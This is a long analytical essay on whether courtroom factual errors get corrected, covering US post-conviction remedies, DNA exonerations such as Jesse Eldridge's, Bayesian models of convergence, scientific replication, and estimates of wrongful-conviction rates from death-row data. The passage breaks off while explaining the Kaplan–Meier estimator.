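# Whether Courtroom Error Corrects Itself: Appeals, New Science and DNA Exonerations

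## What is a courtroom error, and how can one be undone?

A jury, or a judge sitting alone, listens to witnesses, looks at exhibits and decides what happened, such as whether the defendant stabbed the victim or whether a company's product made the plaintiff ill. A verdict that gets this wrong is a factual error. Lawyers more often use the word "error" for a legal error, which is a mistake in applying the rules of trial, such as letting a jury hear evidence that the rules exclude. Either kind can occur without the other. An honest eyewitness's mistake can lead a jury to convict the wrong man in a trial that breaks no rule, and a judge can wrongly instruct the jury at the trial of someone who did what the prosecution alleged.

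Courts make three kinds of factual error. In a false conviction, the court convicts someone who did not commit the crime, including when there was no crime (for example, when an accidental death looked like murder). In a false acquittal, the court acquits someone who did commit the crime. A wrong civil finding makes a person or company pay for harm they did not cause, or denies compensation to a plaintiff whom the defendant did injure. A verdict of not guilty means only that the prosecution failed to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, so jurors who acquit a guilty defendant on weak evidence have followed the law. The outcome is still factually wrong, and any measure of how accurately courts determine the facts has to include it.

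The legal remedies for these errors differ greatly. According to the judiciary's guide, U.S. Courts' *Appeals*, either side in a federal civil case may appeal the verdict. In a federal criminal case, the defendant may appeal a guilty verdict, but the government may not appeal a verdict of not guilty. The constitutional ban on trying someone twice for the same offence generally makes a false acquittal permanent, even if the defendant later confesses. The routes below are therefore almost all ways to undo a conviction.

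### The routes after a conviction in the United States

A convicted person can challenge the verdict in several ways. These differ in who decides the challenge and, more importantly here, in whether the decision-maker will consider new facts.

The first is the direct appeal to a panel of judges in a higher court. Federal appeal courts read the trial record to decide whether the proceedings were fair and whether the judge applied the right law. They "do not retry cases or hear new evidence", according to U.S. Courts. The person appealing has to show a legal error that affected the decision. The judges can also review the trial court's findings of fact, but they defer heavily to them. If they find a mistake but think it made no difference to the outcome, they treat it as harmless error and the conviction stands. The American Bar Association, the main professional body for US lawyers, gives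 the example of a minor but legally improper instruction to the jury. Wrongly admitted evidence, however, may be serious enough for the court to reverse the conviction.

A direct appeal is mostly a remedy for legal errors. It can help correct a factual error when the innocent defendant also has a good legal complaint, but even then the usual result is a second trial, which can go wrong in the same way as the first. Texas courts twice convicted Kerry Max Cook of the same murder and sentenced him to death both times, according to the National Registry of Exonerations' *2024 Annual Report* (2025). Three US universities maintain the Registry, a database of cleared convictions.

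Post-conviction review in the state courts follows the direct appeal. Prisoners normally apply to the court that convicted them and can present new facts, within limits that each state sets. Texas law, for instance, lets a convicted person request new DNA testing if the technology has improved since the conviction. KERA News (2024) reported the case of Willie Thomas, who was sentenced to life without parole in 2011 for a killing at a Fort Worth club. An analyst had testified that the mixture of DNA on a gun from the scene included his. Thomas requested new testing in 2015. In 2021, a better analysis of the same mixture contradicted the testimony, though nobody had found a new object or witness. Prosecutors formally dropped the charges in 2024, nine years after his request.

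A state prisoner who loses in the state courts can petition a federal court for habeas corpus, an old English writ that orders a jailer to justify holding someone. The federal judge decides whether the imprisonment is lawful, which is a narrower question than whether the prisoner committed the crime. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Habeas Corpus* (2024), a legal overview for members of Congress, prisoners get only one chance, with rare exceptions, and must meet strict deadlines. They can get relief only if the state courts have ignored or rejected a valid claim under federal law. Federal judges also work mostly from the state courts' record, so it is hard to introduce new facts.

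Habeas corpus is narrow because of its original purpose. In the early nineteenth century, a federal prisoner could not use the writ against a conviction by a court with proper jurisdiction, even if the judgment was mistaken. The Supreme Court later opened it to complaints of unfair process, such as trials under mob pressure, coerced confessions and the knowing use of perjured testimony. But the Court has yet to hold that a state prisoner on death row can win habeas relief on innocence alone, where the conviction has no constitutional defect, according to the Congressional Research Service. Law360's *The Great Writ In Danger* recounts *Herrera v. Collins* (1993), in which the justices ruled six to three against a man on death row who had new evidence that he said implicated his brother in the murders. Strong evidence of innocence can still help indirectly, by persuading a federal court to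 hear a constitutional claim that the prisoner raised too late.

A defendant can also ask the trial judge for a new trial on the ground of newly discovered evidence. In federal cases, Rule 33 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure allows only three years from the verdict to file this motion, and 14 days for a motion on any other ground. If an appeal is pending in a federal case, the judge cannot grant the motion until the appeal court sends the case back. States have their own deadlines. Judges generally also consider whether the defence could have found the evidence sooner with reasonable effort, and whether it would probably lead to an acquittal.

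Outside the courts, a governor, or the president for federal crimes, can grant clemency by pardoning a prisoner or shortening the sentence, though in some states only with a board's agreement. No rules of evidence apply, so the decision-maker can consider any new fact, and can refuse without giving a reason. The majority in *Herrera* pointed to clemency as the traditional remedy for prisoners whom the courts can no longer help. It is an uneven substitute for a court's finding, because an official can grant a pardon out of mercy without deciding whether the prisoner is guilty, and the pardon can leave the conviction in place. Gilbert Merritt III, whom a Virginia court had convicted of murder on an acquaintance's false testimony, received a conditional pardon in 2022. According to the Registry's annual report, he was exonerated only in 2024, after the state's supreme court upheld a habeas corpus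 ruling in his favour.

England differs in a few important ways. The Court of Appeal can receive fresh evidence on an ordinary appeal if it thinks this necessary or expedient in the interests of justice, and it must quash a conviction it considers unsafe. A public body, the Criminal Cases Review Commission, has its own powers to investigate old convictions and can send them back to that court, with no time limit. English law also has a narrow remedy for false acquittals. Since 2005, the Court of Appeal has been able to set aside an acquittal for certain grave crimes and order a retrial when new and compelling evidence appears.

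### What every correction needs

Whichever route a prisoner takes, a factual error can be undone only if some evidence of the truth survives, someone looks for it, and an authority with power over the verdict accepts it.

Jesse Eldridge of Dallas is most of the way through this chain. He left jail on bond on 4 December 2026, more than three decades after the murder for which he was serving a life sentence. The victim, Keow Gove, was a 53-year-old school employee who was stabbed to death in 1991. Rabb and Freemon (2026), in *Dallas man freed over 30 years after crime new DNA evidence says*, reported for the television station FOX 4 that new tests had found other people's DNA on Gove's body. The prosecution relied almost entirely on Eldridge's younger brother Troy, according to *Dallas County Judge* (2026), a report on the ruling by the local news site The Dallas Focal. Troy testified that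 the two were out jogging when he saw Jesse grab Gove from behind, and that Jesse later came back with blood on his shirt. Most accounts date the conviction to 1994, but the Dallas Focal report gives January 1996.

The trace survived because Gove fought her attacker and investigators preserved what was under her fingernails. Tests before the trial had detected only her own DNA beneath the nails of her right hand. Dallas County then kept the material. Judge Jennifer Balido, who heard Eldridge's application, said the county is one of the few in the country that keep DNA evidence "forever", according to The Dallas Focal's *Dallas Man Released After 33 Years as New DNA Evidence Points to* (2026).

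The Innocence Project of Texas, a non-profit legal group, began reviewing the case in 2016, but its first rounds of testing over the next few years produced almost nothing. In 2020 Eldridge's brother Troy withdrew his testimony, saying he had given it because he feared prosecution himself. In March 2025 a laboratory with more sensitive methods reported male DNA under the nails of both of Gove's hands. The results excluded Eldridge as the source of either profile, and of male DNA in a stain on her clothing. One of the profiles from her nails matched a man, now dead, who had lived near her. Police have not identified the other. A DNA exclusion shows only that a person did not leave a particular trace, and people do pick up DNA under their nails from ordinary contact. The exclusion is strong evidence here because Gove had struggled with her killer, and because almost no evidence against Eldridge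 remained after his brother's recantation.

The district attorney's office agreed that Eldridge deserved relief on three grounds: the new scientific evidence, the false testimony and actual innocence. Balido found that he was innocent and that no reasonable juror would have convicted him in light of the new evidence. But her ruling is a recommendation, and the conviction stands until the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals, the state's highest criminal court, acts on it. The court had not done so when The Dallas Focal's *Dallas Judge Finds Jesse Eldridge Innocent in 1991 Murder, Citing New DNA* (2026) appeared on 6 December. For comparison, in an earlier Dallas case, a judge recommended relief for Martin Santillan in December 2022, the higher court granted it ten weeks later, and the case was dismissed in March 2023, according to the Innocence Project of Texas' *Martin Santillan*.

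Eldridge's case could have failed at any of these points, and other cases have stalled at each. Sometimes the trace is weaker. Proof is straightforward when the real offender's DNA is available and does not match the defendant, according to a summary of Registry data from the Office of Justice Programs, part of the US Justice Department; it is harder otherwise, and hardest when no crime took place, because there is no offender to find. A trace can also stay undisclosed in a file. A Missouri court vacated Sandra Hemme's murder conviction because prosecutors had not disclosed favourable evidence when she pleaded guilty. She had served more than 43 years by the time the case ended in 2024. Rodney Reed, a Texas prisoner, wants to test the belt that prosecutors say he used to kill a woman, and Law360's *DNA Can Prove Your Innocence* describes decades of unsuccessful attempts to get it to a laboratory.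 In Cook's case, DNA pointed to another man in 1999, two months after Cook had pleaded guilty in return for his release, but the Court of Criminal Appeals did not declare Cook innocent until 2024.

A completed correction is usually called an exoneration, an official decision that clears a convicted person after new evidence of innocence. The National Registry of Exonerations' *Interpreting Registry Data* requires that the person be free of all consequences of the conviction. It accepts a declaration of innocence, a full pardon, an acquittal at a retrial or a dismissal of the charges, even if the official did not cite the evidence of innocence as the reason. Eldridge does not yet qualify. Other bodies define exoneration differently. In NYU Law's *Exoneration Common Usage Unintended Consequences* (2026), Patricia Cummings and Emily Maw trace many disputes to the lack of a universal definition.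 Both have run conviction integrity units, teams in a prosecutor's office that re-examine its past convictions. One court had complained that a district attorney's office gave a false impression of innocence by conceding cases in which the prisoner might well be guilty. Because a tally of exonerations counts official acts, it leaves out innocent people whom no official has cleared, and it may include a few people who were guilty.

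### Correcting a case and learning from it

If the higher court agrees with Balido, Eldridge will have a case correction, the undoing of a particular wrong verdict. That alone would not help the next defendant whose frightened relative gives false evidence. Learning across cases means that later verdicts become more accurate, whether or not anyone undoes the earlier ones. For example, police who test fingernail scrapings with current methods before they charge anyone will spare some innocent suspects, even while people convicted without such tests remain in prison. The hope is that case corrections lead to learning across cases. The National Institute of Corrections' *The National Registry of Exonerations* gives the database's purpose as preventing false convictions "by learning from past errors".

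Optimists hold that the physical traces of an event can outlast a mistaken verdict. Appeals, new evidence and better science give the courts repeated chances to find those traces, and DNA exonerations show that the courts do, sometimes after thirty years. Balido said at Eldridge's hearing that science "does catch up with the evidence", and Justice Antonin Scalia argued in 2006 that reversing a wrongful conviction is a success of the system.

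Pessimists see the same cases as a few errors that happened to leave testable evidence, in a place that happened to keep it, with a lawyer who carried on after the first tests failed. They argue that most crimes leave no such evidence, and that a wrong verdict in one of those cases looks the same from outside as a right one. On this view, exonerations prove that courts make factual errors but are very weak evidence of what share of those errors is corrected.

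## Why do beliefs about the physical world tend towards the truth, and does a court meet the same conditions?

Optimists about the courts rely on an analogy with science, where accumulating measurements have often corrected mistaken beliefs about the physical world. Probability theory explains why this happens and what conditions it requires, so we can check whether courts meet them.

### How evidence moves a belief

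It is easiest to follow the arithmetic in odds. Someone who thinks a suspect is 95% likely to be guilty gives odds of 19 to 1 on guilt, because 95 divided by 5 is 19. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability when evidence arrives, then takes a simple form:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a piece of evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. For example, a test might clear 75% of innocent suspects and 25% of guilty ones. A suspect is then three times as likely to be cleared if innocent as if guilty, so a clearing result divides the odds of guilt by three.

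If an innocent person leaves the trial with odds of 19 to 1 on guilt and five independent tests of this kind all clear them, the odds fall from 19 to about 6.3, then 2.1, 0.70, 0.23 and finally 19/243, or 0.078, which is a probability of guilt of about 7%. An observer who began almost certain of guilt now thinks the person is probably innocent.

With tests this weak, an innocent person would get five clearing results out of five only about 24% of the time. Beliefs still drift towards the truth because the truth determines the mix of results. About three in four tests will clear an innocent suspect and about three in four will implicate a guilty one, so the misleading results cancel only some of the accurate ones, and the surplus grows with more tests. The chance that the odds that our innocent person is guilty have dropped below even is 63% after five tests and 96% after twenty.

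Time does not appear in the formula. If nobody runs another test, the belief stays at 95% for as long as anyone holds it.

Repeating testimony hardly helps either. Suppose an eyewitness who honestly picked out the wrong man testifies again at a retrial. She will almost certainly give the same account whether or not she was right, because she has already committed herself to it. If the chance that she repeats it is 98% when the man is guilty and 97% when he is innocent, the likelihood ratio is 1.01, and the odds of guilt go from 19 to about 19.2. Agreement among twelve jurors doesn't count as twelve independent observations either, because they all heard the same witnesses.

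All this assumes that people know roughly how strong each piece of evidence is. If an expert tells jurors that a match makes guilt a thousand times more likely when the true factor is two, more evidence of that kind will take them further from the truth. This happened with some forensic methods that scientists later discredited.

### What convergence requires

In 1878 the American scientist and philosopher Charles S. Peirce, in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear*, based his definition of truth on this kind of convergence. His main example was the speed of light. One investigator works it out from the transits of Venus, another from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, and others from laboratory apparatus. Their first results may differ, but as each improves the method, the figures move together "toward a destined centre". Peirce defined truth as "the opinion which is fated to be ultimately agreed to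 by all who investigate".

He was describing where investigation would end up if people carried it far enough, and he set no date for it. He wrote that human perversity could postpone agreement indefinitely, and might even lead everyone to accept an arbitrary proposition for as long as the human race lasts.

Peirce also raised the objection that matters most for courts, that many small facts of history are lost for good. He replied that it is unphilosophical to assume that a long enough investigation would leave a clear question unanswered. He pointed out that a few years earlier, nobody would have expected to learn what the stars are made of.

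I think this example applies less well to a criminal case than to astronomy. Light keeps arriving from a star, so astronomers with better instruments can look again. A stabbing happens once, and if nobody kept the scrapings from the victim's fingernails, there is nothing to examine with a better instrument. Peirce could answer that some other trace may turn up in a thousand years. That answer would defend his definition of truth, but evidence found that late could not help the prisoner.

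The mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a more exact result in 1962. Two people begin with different probabilities, P and Q, for everything that might happen in an endless series of observations. They watch the same series and both update by Bayes' rule. The theorem needs one condition, absolute continuity, which QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, sets out formally: any event that has zero probability under P must also have zero probability under Q. Then, with probability 1 according to Q, the two sets of forecasts merge. In symbols, where A is any event in the future of the series and xₙ is the nth observation:

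largest value over all A of |P(A | x₁, …, xₙ) − Q(A | x₁, …, xₙ)| → 0 as n → ∞

If the condition holds in both directions, both people can be certain that their forecasts will merge. Miller and Sanchirico (1996) put the condition more plainly in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, saying that the two people have to agree on which events are possible.

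The result about agreement also applies to truth if Q is the process that actually generates the observations. Someone whose starting beliefs do not rule out what that process produces will eventually forecast almost as well as someone who knew the process from the start.

The theorem doesn't establish how quickly people's beliefs converge. Two people who have both ruled out the truth can still come to agree on the same falsehood. The theorem also assumes that both people have the same observations, but police and defence lawyers often have different files.

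The most important limit is that the theorem is about forecasts of future observations, while a verdict is about the past. Suppose one person thinks a prisoner is 95% likely to be guilty, another thinks 5%, and every trace of the crime has gone. No further evidence will appear whether the prisoner is guilty or innocent, so the two make the same forecasts and can disagree about the prisoner's guilt for ever.

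For a belief about a particular past event to move reliably towards the truth, then, we need roughly the following:

- Observations that bear on the question keep arriving.
- They are at least partly independent of one another.
- Nobody has ruled out the true hypothesis in advance. Someone who gives innocence a probability of zero will still give it zero after any number of tests.
- Whoever holds the belief can reopen the question when something new comes in.

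Research on the speed of light meets these conditions about as well as anything does.

### How courts compare

*Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) is the Supreme Court decision on when federal judges should let juries hear scientific experts. In it, Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that scientific conclusions are "subject to perpetual revision", while the law must resolve disputes "finally and quickly". He accepted that judges who screen experts will sometimes keep a sound new idea from the jury.

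The philosopher Susan Haack (2019), in *"Scientific Inference" vs. "Legal Reasoning"?*, agrees that science and law differ, but criticises Blackmun for assuming that science owes its success to a special method. On her account, scientists make the same kinds of inference as detectives and historians, with much better tools for gathering and weighing evidence. Science and law differ instead in their purposes, constraints and cultures. If she is right, a court's trouble with convergence could come from the conditions jurors work under, even if they reason well.

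The supply of observations can be good before the verdict, because each side has a motive to look for evidence that the other would miss. According to Haack, an adversarial trial could reach the truth often enough if lawyers on both sides search effectively and expose weak evidence in cross-examination, judges rule correctly on what the jury may hear, and jurors understand their task. Haack adds that these assumptions become less realistic as more cases end in plea bargains and settlements. Even at a trial, nobody has the job of finding out who committed the crime. The lawyers argue for their side, the judge applies the rules, and the jury decides whether the admissible evidence meets the standard of proof.

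New evidence usually stops coming in after the verdict, because the police normally have little reason to go on investigating a crime for which someone is in prison. Scientific inquiry, by contrast, "takes the time it takes", in Haack's phrase. Haack argued in *Irreconcilable Differences?* (2009) that because the law aims to settle disputes promptly, courts often put questions to scientists before all the evidence is in. The verdict then fixes a belief that a scientist would still regard as provisional.

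The evidence in a trial is only sometimes independent. A trial can combine unrelated sources, such as a phone record and a stranger's testimony. Expert evidence is more doubtful. According to Haack's *Irreconcilable Differences?*, lawyers choose experts who will support their client, so the evidence often comes from the margins of scientific opinion. If a lawyer can find a supportive expert for almost any claim, the expert's appearance in court is about as likely when the claim is false as when it is true, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

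Repeated checks of the same kind can also all miss the same thing. Haack notes that Annie Dookhan, a laboratory technician who became notorious for misconduct, had reportedly been cross-examined 150 times without any lawyer exposing it.

Appeals are the clearest case of rereading old evidence. In a manuscript on inquiry, Peirce held that no argument can correctly reveal a wholly new fact unless it rests on new evidence. Judges who study a trial record can notice that the jury gave some testimony too much weight, which improves their estimate of the likelihood ratio. But they can't learn from the record whose DNA was on an object that nobody tested.

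Courts do best on keeping hypotheses open, at least before the verdict. The presumption of innocence requires jurors to start by treating innocence as possible and to reject it only on strong evidence. Many researchers are less careful with hypotheses they dislike. But jurors mostly consider the explanations that the lawyers put to them. If both sides assume that a death was murder and argue only about who did it, the jury may never consider whether it was an accident.

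Rules of evidence are a separate matter because they exclude information rather than hypotheses. Haack finds nothing like them in science. The rules can reduce accuracy when they exclude good evidence, and improve it when they exclude poor evidence that jurors would have overrated.

### Finality and the right to reopen

Courts differ most from science in how hard it is to reopen a question. Peirce wrote in another manuscript that "when doubt is set at rest inquiry must stop", but he was describing people who no longer feel doubt. A court's final judgment stops the official inquiry even if many people still doubt the result.

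The best-known statement about this is Justice Robert Jackson's in *Brown v. Allen* (1953), a Supreme Court case on how federal courts should use habeas corpus to review the fairness of state trials. The decision is often credited with broadening that review, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Brown v. Allen (1953)*. Jackson agreed with the result but worried about where habeas corpus was heading. He argued that when one court reviews another, it will reverse some share of the decisions simply because judges have different outlooks, and that a court above the Supreme Court would reverse many of the Supreme Court's own reversals. The justices, he wrote, are "infallible only because we are final".

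The passage is often quoted as an admission of fallibility, but it is also about evidence. Astronomers' figures for the speed of light converge because each astronomer measures the same thing afresh. A series of courts reading one transcript gets no new evidence of what happened, so the last answer need not be more accurate than the first. Jackson thought the trial court was better placed to decide disputed facts because it had seen the witnesses and had more time.

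He also gave a practical argument for finality. State prisoners filed 127 habeas petitions in federal trial courts in 1941 and 541 in 1952, and only 1.8% of petitioners succeeded in 1952. He warned that a judge who has to search a haystack for a needle is likely to conclude that the needle is not worth finding. If so, unlimited petitions could make it harder for an innocent prisoner to get noticed. We can't tell from his figures how many petitioners were innocent, though, because they complained mainly of violations of their rights.

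Jackson objected mainly to prisoners who bring the same question back on the same evidence. Bayes' rule supports him there, because an observation should not change the odds again once everyone has counted it. New evidence can change them, and he accepted that a prisoner could renew a habeas petition on that basis if the issue was the convicting court's jurisdiction. He described a harsher rule for ordinary judgments, which usually bind the parties "even if new facts are discovered". The exception is a motion for a new trial, which a judge can generally refuse and which has a time limit. The federal limit is three years, and it bars later motions however strong the new evidence is.

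Even a prisoner who gets back into court must meet a stricter standard than at trial. Suppose a court overturns a conviction only if it is 95% sure of innocence. The odds of guilt would have to fall from 19:1 to 1:19, which takes a combined likelihood ratio of 361. The five tests in the earlier example give only 243, so the judges would think the prisoner about 93% likely to be innocent and still leave the conviction in place. A sixth clearing result would change the outcome. Real legal standards are not percentages, but requiring the prisoner to show that no reasonable juror would have convicted has a similar effect.

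Haack thinks the law is right to value promptness and finality. People need to know where they stand, and a dispute that anyone can revive at any time is hardly resolved. But she argues that the same attitude would be bizarre in science, where nobody could decree that a theory will stand whatever new evidence comes in. The law is sometimes more flexible. When DNA identification arrived, some US jurisdictions issued "John Doe" warrants, which can identify an unknown suspect by a DNA profile, or suspended the time limits for prosecuting certain crimes. Those changes helped prosecutors bring late charges but did not give convicted people more time to challenge their convictions.

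### A ceiling on correction

A simple model shows what happens when only some errors can ever be corrected. Take all the false convictions from a single year. Let s be the share for which decisive evidence survives. Let a be the share of those that someone pursues and an authority accepts. Suppose that these correctable cases come to light at a steady yearly rate λ, so that a fraction e^(−λt) of them is still waiting after t years. Then

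share corrected by year t = s × a × (1 − e^(−λt))

If, for illustration, s is 0.2, a is 0.5 and λ is 0.1, the courts will have corrected 6.3% of the errors after 10 years and 8.6% after 20, and they will never correct more than 10%. The remaining 90% either left no decisive evidence or were never successfully challenged.

The table varies one assumption at a time. In the last row, 5% of the evidence not yet used is discarded or decays each year.

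| Illustrative assumptions | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 40 years | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.2, a = 0.5, λ = 0.1 | 6.3% | 8.6% | 9.8% | 10% |
| Corrections come twice as fast (λ = 0.2) | 8.6% | 9.8% | 10.0% | 10% |
| All surviving evidence is pursued and accepted (a = 1) | 12.6% | 17.3% | 19.6% | 20% |
| Evidence is lost at 5% a year | 5.2% | 6.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

Working faster corrects errors sooner, but it doesn't raise the ceiling on how many the courts can ever correct unless evidence is disappearing in the meantime. Otherwise, the ceiling rises only if more evidence survives or more of the surviving evidence reaches someone who will act on it. For false acquittals in the United States, which are generally permanent, *a* is close to zero.

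A steady stream of exonerations is consistent with either a low or a high ceiling on the share of errors that are ever corrected. In the first row of the table, where only a tenth of errors can ever be corrected, corrections initially arrive at 1% of all errors per year. They would start at the same rate if every error were correctable and λ were 0.01. An observer in the early years could not easily tell the two cases apart.

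The model is crude, partly because it treats s as fixed. Better laboratory methods can make old material decisive, as they did with the fingernail evidence in Jesse Eldridge's case. This is the optimists' strongest point, because such methods can raise the ceiling considerably, though they can't help where nobody kept the material or the offender left none.

### Errors that science leaves standing

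So far I have compared courts with science at its best. The speed of light is a fundamental quantity that many people have reasons to remeasure. Most published claims get much less attention. Haack herself warns that scientific consensus can fail to follow the evidence, because researchers cut corners, defend old positions and depend on funders with other interests.

In *Why Science Is Not Necessarily Self-Correcting*, John Ioannidis (2012) argued that psychology rarely corrected its false discoveries because hardly anyone tried to replicate them. Correction happens when a sound replication, meaning a fresh test of the same claim, exposes a false discovery. A survey of the 100 most-cited psychology journals since 1900 found that about 1% of papers were replications. Entirely different researchers had carried out fewer than half of those, so these checks were often not independent.

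Most false claims therefore became what Ioannidis called "unchallenged fallacies". He put them at 53% of psychology's claimed discoveries, as an indicative figure within a range of 30% to 95%. The reasoning again uses Bayes' rule. If one in ten of the effects psychologists look for is real, the starting odds are 1 to 9. A typical study detects a real effect 35% of the time and reports an effect 5% of the time when there is none, a likelihood ratio of 7. The odds that a positive finding is true are then 7 to 9, so about 56% of such findings are false, and replication catches very few of them. This result depends heavily on the one-in-ten guess. If half the effects were real, only about an eighth of the positive findings would be false.

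Scientific evidence gets lost too. Ioannidis thought that little of the raw data behind twenty-year-old papers was likely to be available. He was also not convinced that computers and aircraft prove that science works. These technologies show that some results are right, but the number of correct results can grow while the proportion of results that are correct falls.

More recent work has replaced some of this estimation with direct tests. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), by Brian Nosek, Timothy Errington and a large team, reports replications of 274 positive claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. Most of the replications were large enough to detect an effect of the original size. By the usual statistical test, 49% of the papers replicated. About 40% showed no clear effect, and in about 10% the result was significant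 but did not match the original pattern. The median effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original papers to 0.10 in the replications.

These figures don't show how many papers are false, because a replication can itself be wrong or differ from the original study in some way that matters. The replication rate also depended on how success was defined, ranging from 29% to 75% across thirteen definitions. The team found no significant trend by year of publication, so there is no clear sign that researchers' published claims became more reliable over that decade. The problem extends beyond the social sciences. Zimmer (2026), in The New York Times, recalled an earlier project in which fewer than half of 50 cancer-biology experiments withstood replication.

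So a false claim in a journal can stand for years, as a false verdict can, but for a different reason. In the model, s is often close to 1 for a claim about how people or cells generally behave, because researchers can recruit new volunteers or grow new cells. Correction is limited by a, the share of errors that anyone pursues, which funding can raise. The 2026 replications were part of a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026).

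For a wrongful conviction, both s and a can be low. More lawyers and laboratories would raise a, but they can't recover material that the police threw away. The replication team could also start with a random selection of papers, even if practical limits then determined which ones it tested. Exonerations mostly start with someone protesting their innocence, which makes it much harder to estimate how many errors remain in convictions that nobody has re-examined.

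## How many wrongful convictions are ever undone?

By December 2025 the National Registry of Exonerations had recorded 3,754 exonerations in the United States since 1989. We can't calculate what share of wrongful convictions this represents, because nobody knows how many innocent people the courts have convicted.

It is tempting to go the other way and use exonerations to measure the errors. But dividing exonerations by convictions gives a mixture of two quantities:

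exonerations ÷ convictions = error rate × share of errors corrected

Suppose that courts convict a million people, 10,000 of whom are innocent, and that officials later clear 100 of those 10,000. Exonerations would equal 0.01% of convictions, although the true error rate is 1%. The percentage would be the same if courts had made only 100 errors and every one had been corrected, so it can't show whether courts are very accurate or rarely discover their mistakes.

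The second factor is probably small. Zalman and Norris (2021), in *Measuring Innocence*, think wrongful convictions greatly outnumber known exonerations, "perhaps by several orders of magnitude".

### The argument in *Kansas v. Marsh*

Justice Antonin Scalia relied on a fraction of this kind in *Kansas v. Marsh* (2006). Kansas required a death sentence when jurors found the considerations for and against it evenly balanced, and the Supreme Court upheld the law by five votes to four. The defendant's innocence was not at issue, but Justice David Souter, dissenting with three colleagues, wrote that the Court had to account for "a new body of fact", the repeated exonerations of people on death row since 1989. He thought it obtuse to prefer death in a tie, given what these cases showed about the hazards of capital prosecutions. *Souter Passant, Scalia Rampant* (Gross, 2006) describes the exchange.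 Its author, the law professor Samuel Gross, was himself involved, because Souter had relied partly on a study by Gross and several students of 340 exonerations between 1989 and 2003.

Scalia answered that when a court reverses a wrongful conviction, or a governor pardons an innocent prisoner, the system has succeeded. Baptist News Global reported that he called these procedures "part and parcel of the multiple assurances" that come before an execution. *Justice Scalia Does the Math* (2008), a post on a sociology blog, reproduces a calculation he quoted from Joshua Marquis, an Oregon prosecutor. Marquis assumed that there were roughly ten times as many innocent prisoners as the 340 exonerations, and rounded the result up to 4,000. He divided that by the 15 million felony convictions of the same fifteen years to get an error rate of 0.027%, or "a success rate of 99.973 percent".

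The denominator is easier to criticise. According to Gross, 96% of the known exonerations were for rape or murder, which make up less than one in fifty felony convictions. An exoneration took ten years on average, and most people convicted of burglary, assault or drug offences are released long before that, so few of them have a reason to keep fighting their convictions. Dividing Marquis's 4,000 by rape and murder convictions alone raises the rate about fiftyfold, to 1.3%.

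The numerator is a guess. Marquis multiplied the 340 cases by ten, which he considered generous, but nothing in those cases shows whether the right factor is ten or a hundred. Scalia complained that the count was too high because he believed that two of the 340 were guilty. Gross accepted that a few might be, since the study had counted official decisions, but removing two cases barely changes the result. The dispute was about the death penalty, and officials had already exonerated 1.6% of the people sentenced to death since 1973. That is about sixty times Scalia's rate, even without counting errors that nobody has found.

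Scalia's point about success is harder to dismiss, because each exoneration shows that at least one route to correction worked. A country with no exonerations would be more worrying than one with thousands. But the number of exonerations doesn't show how many innocent prisoners the safeguards missed.

Gross notes that there is no generally available procedure for exonerating someone after an execution, so the absence of official exonerations among the executed is weak evidence that none were innocent. Scalia had written that if a state had recently executed an innocent person, the name "would be shouted from the rooftops". Gross replied with four names, though no official had exonerated any of them. One was Carlos DeLuna, whom Texas executed in 1989 for stabbing a shop clerk. DeLuna had blamed a man called Carlos Hernandez, whom the prosecution described to the jury as a "phantom". The Chicago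 Tribune later found that Hernandez was real, looked like DeLuna, had a long record of knife attacks and had repeatedly told friends and relatives that he was the killer.

### Following 7,482 death sentences

A better estimate needs a group of convictions in which people search hard for almost every error. Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014), in *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death*, argued that death row comes closest. About 95% of felony convictions in the United States result from plea bargains, and few of these are reviewed. Death sentences almost always follow a jury trial, courts review all of them, and the prisoners nearly always have lawyers while on death row. Death sentences made up less than 0.1% of prison sentences but accounted for about 12% of known exonerations from 1989 to early 2012.

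The team followed everyone whom US courts sentenced to death from 1973 to 2004. At the end of 2004 their situation was as follows:

| Status on 31 December 2004 | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Still on death row | 3,449 | 46.1% |
| Off death row but still in prison | 2,675 | 35.8% |
| Executed | 943 | 12.6% |
| Died on death row of other causes | 298 | 4.0% |
| Exonerated | 117 | 1.6% |

The 1.6% is too low to serve as an error rate, for two reasons. Some of these prisoners had arrived only a year or two earlier, while an exoneration took ten years on average. And many people leave death row because a court or governor reduces their sentence to life in prison, after which lawyers and judges pay much less attention to their case.

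The team tested how much this loss of attention matters with a Cox model, a standard statistical method, which compared exoneration rates in two groups of prisoners at the same time since conviction. Prisoners who no longer faced execution were exonerated at about one-eighth the rate (0.131) of those who still did. The 95% confidence interval is 0.064 to 0.266, so the true ratio could plausibly be between a sixteenth and a quarter. Of the 117 exonerations, 107 resulted from proceedings that began while the prisoner was under threat of execution. The team counted these as exonerations under threat even if the prisoner left death row before the case ended.

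This result matters for the optimists' case because reducing a sentence does not change the physical evidence. In the earlier model of correction, *s* (surviving evidence) stays the same while *a* (successful pursuit of it) falls sharply. The comparison was not an experiment, since courts chose who left death row. But the team argues that judges and governors are more willing to remove people whose guilt is in doubt. If so, innocent people are more common among those who left, and the comparison understates the effect of losing attention.

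### From 1.6% to 4.1%

The team then estimated how many prisoners would be exonerated if everyone stayed under threat of execution. They used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use when some patients leave a study early. Medical studies usually use it to track deaths, but here it tracks exonerations, so a prisoner who remains on death row counts as having "survived".

An invented example shows the idea. Suppose 1,000 people arrive on death row. In the first year courts exonerate 10 of them and move 490 others to ordinary prisons, which leaves 500. In the second year courts exonerate 5 of those 500. The simple proportion is 15 out of 1,000, or 1.5%. But the chance of exoneration was 1% in each year for people who were still there. Someone who stayed for both years had a 0.99 × 0.99 chance of not being exonerated, so the cumulative chance of exoneration is 1.99%. In general,

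cumulative chance = 1 − (1 − d₁/n₁)(1 − d₂/n₂)(1 − d₃/n₃)…

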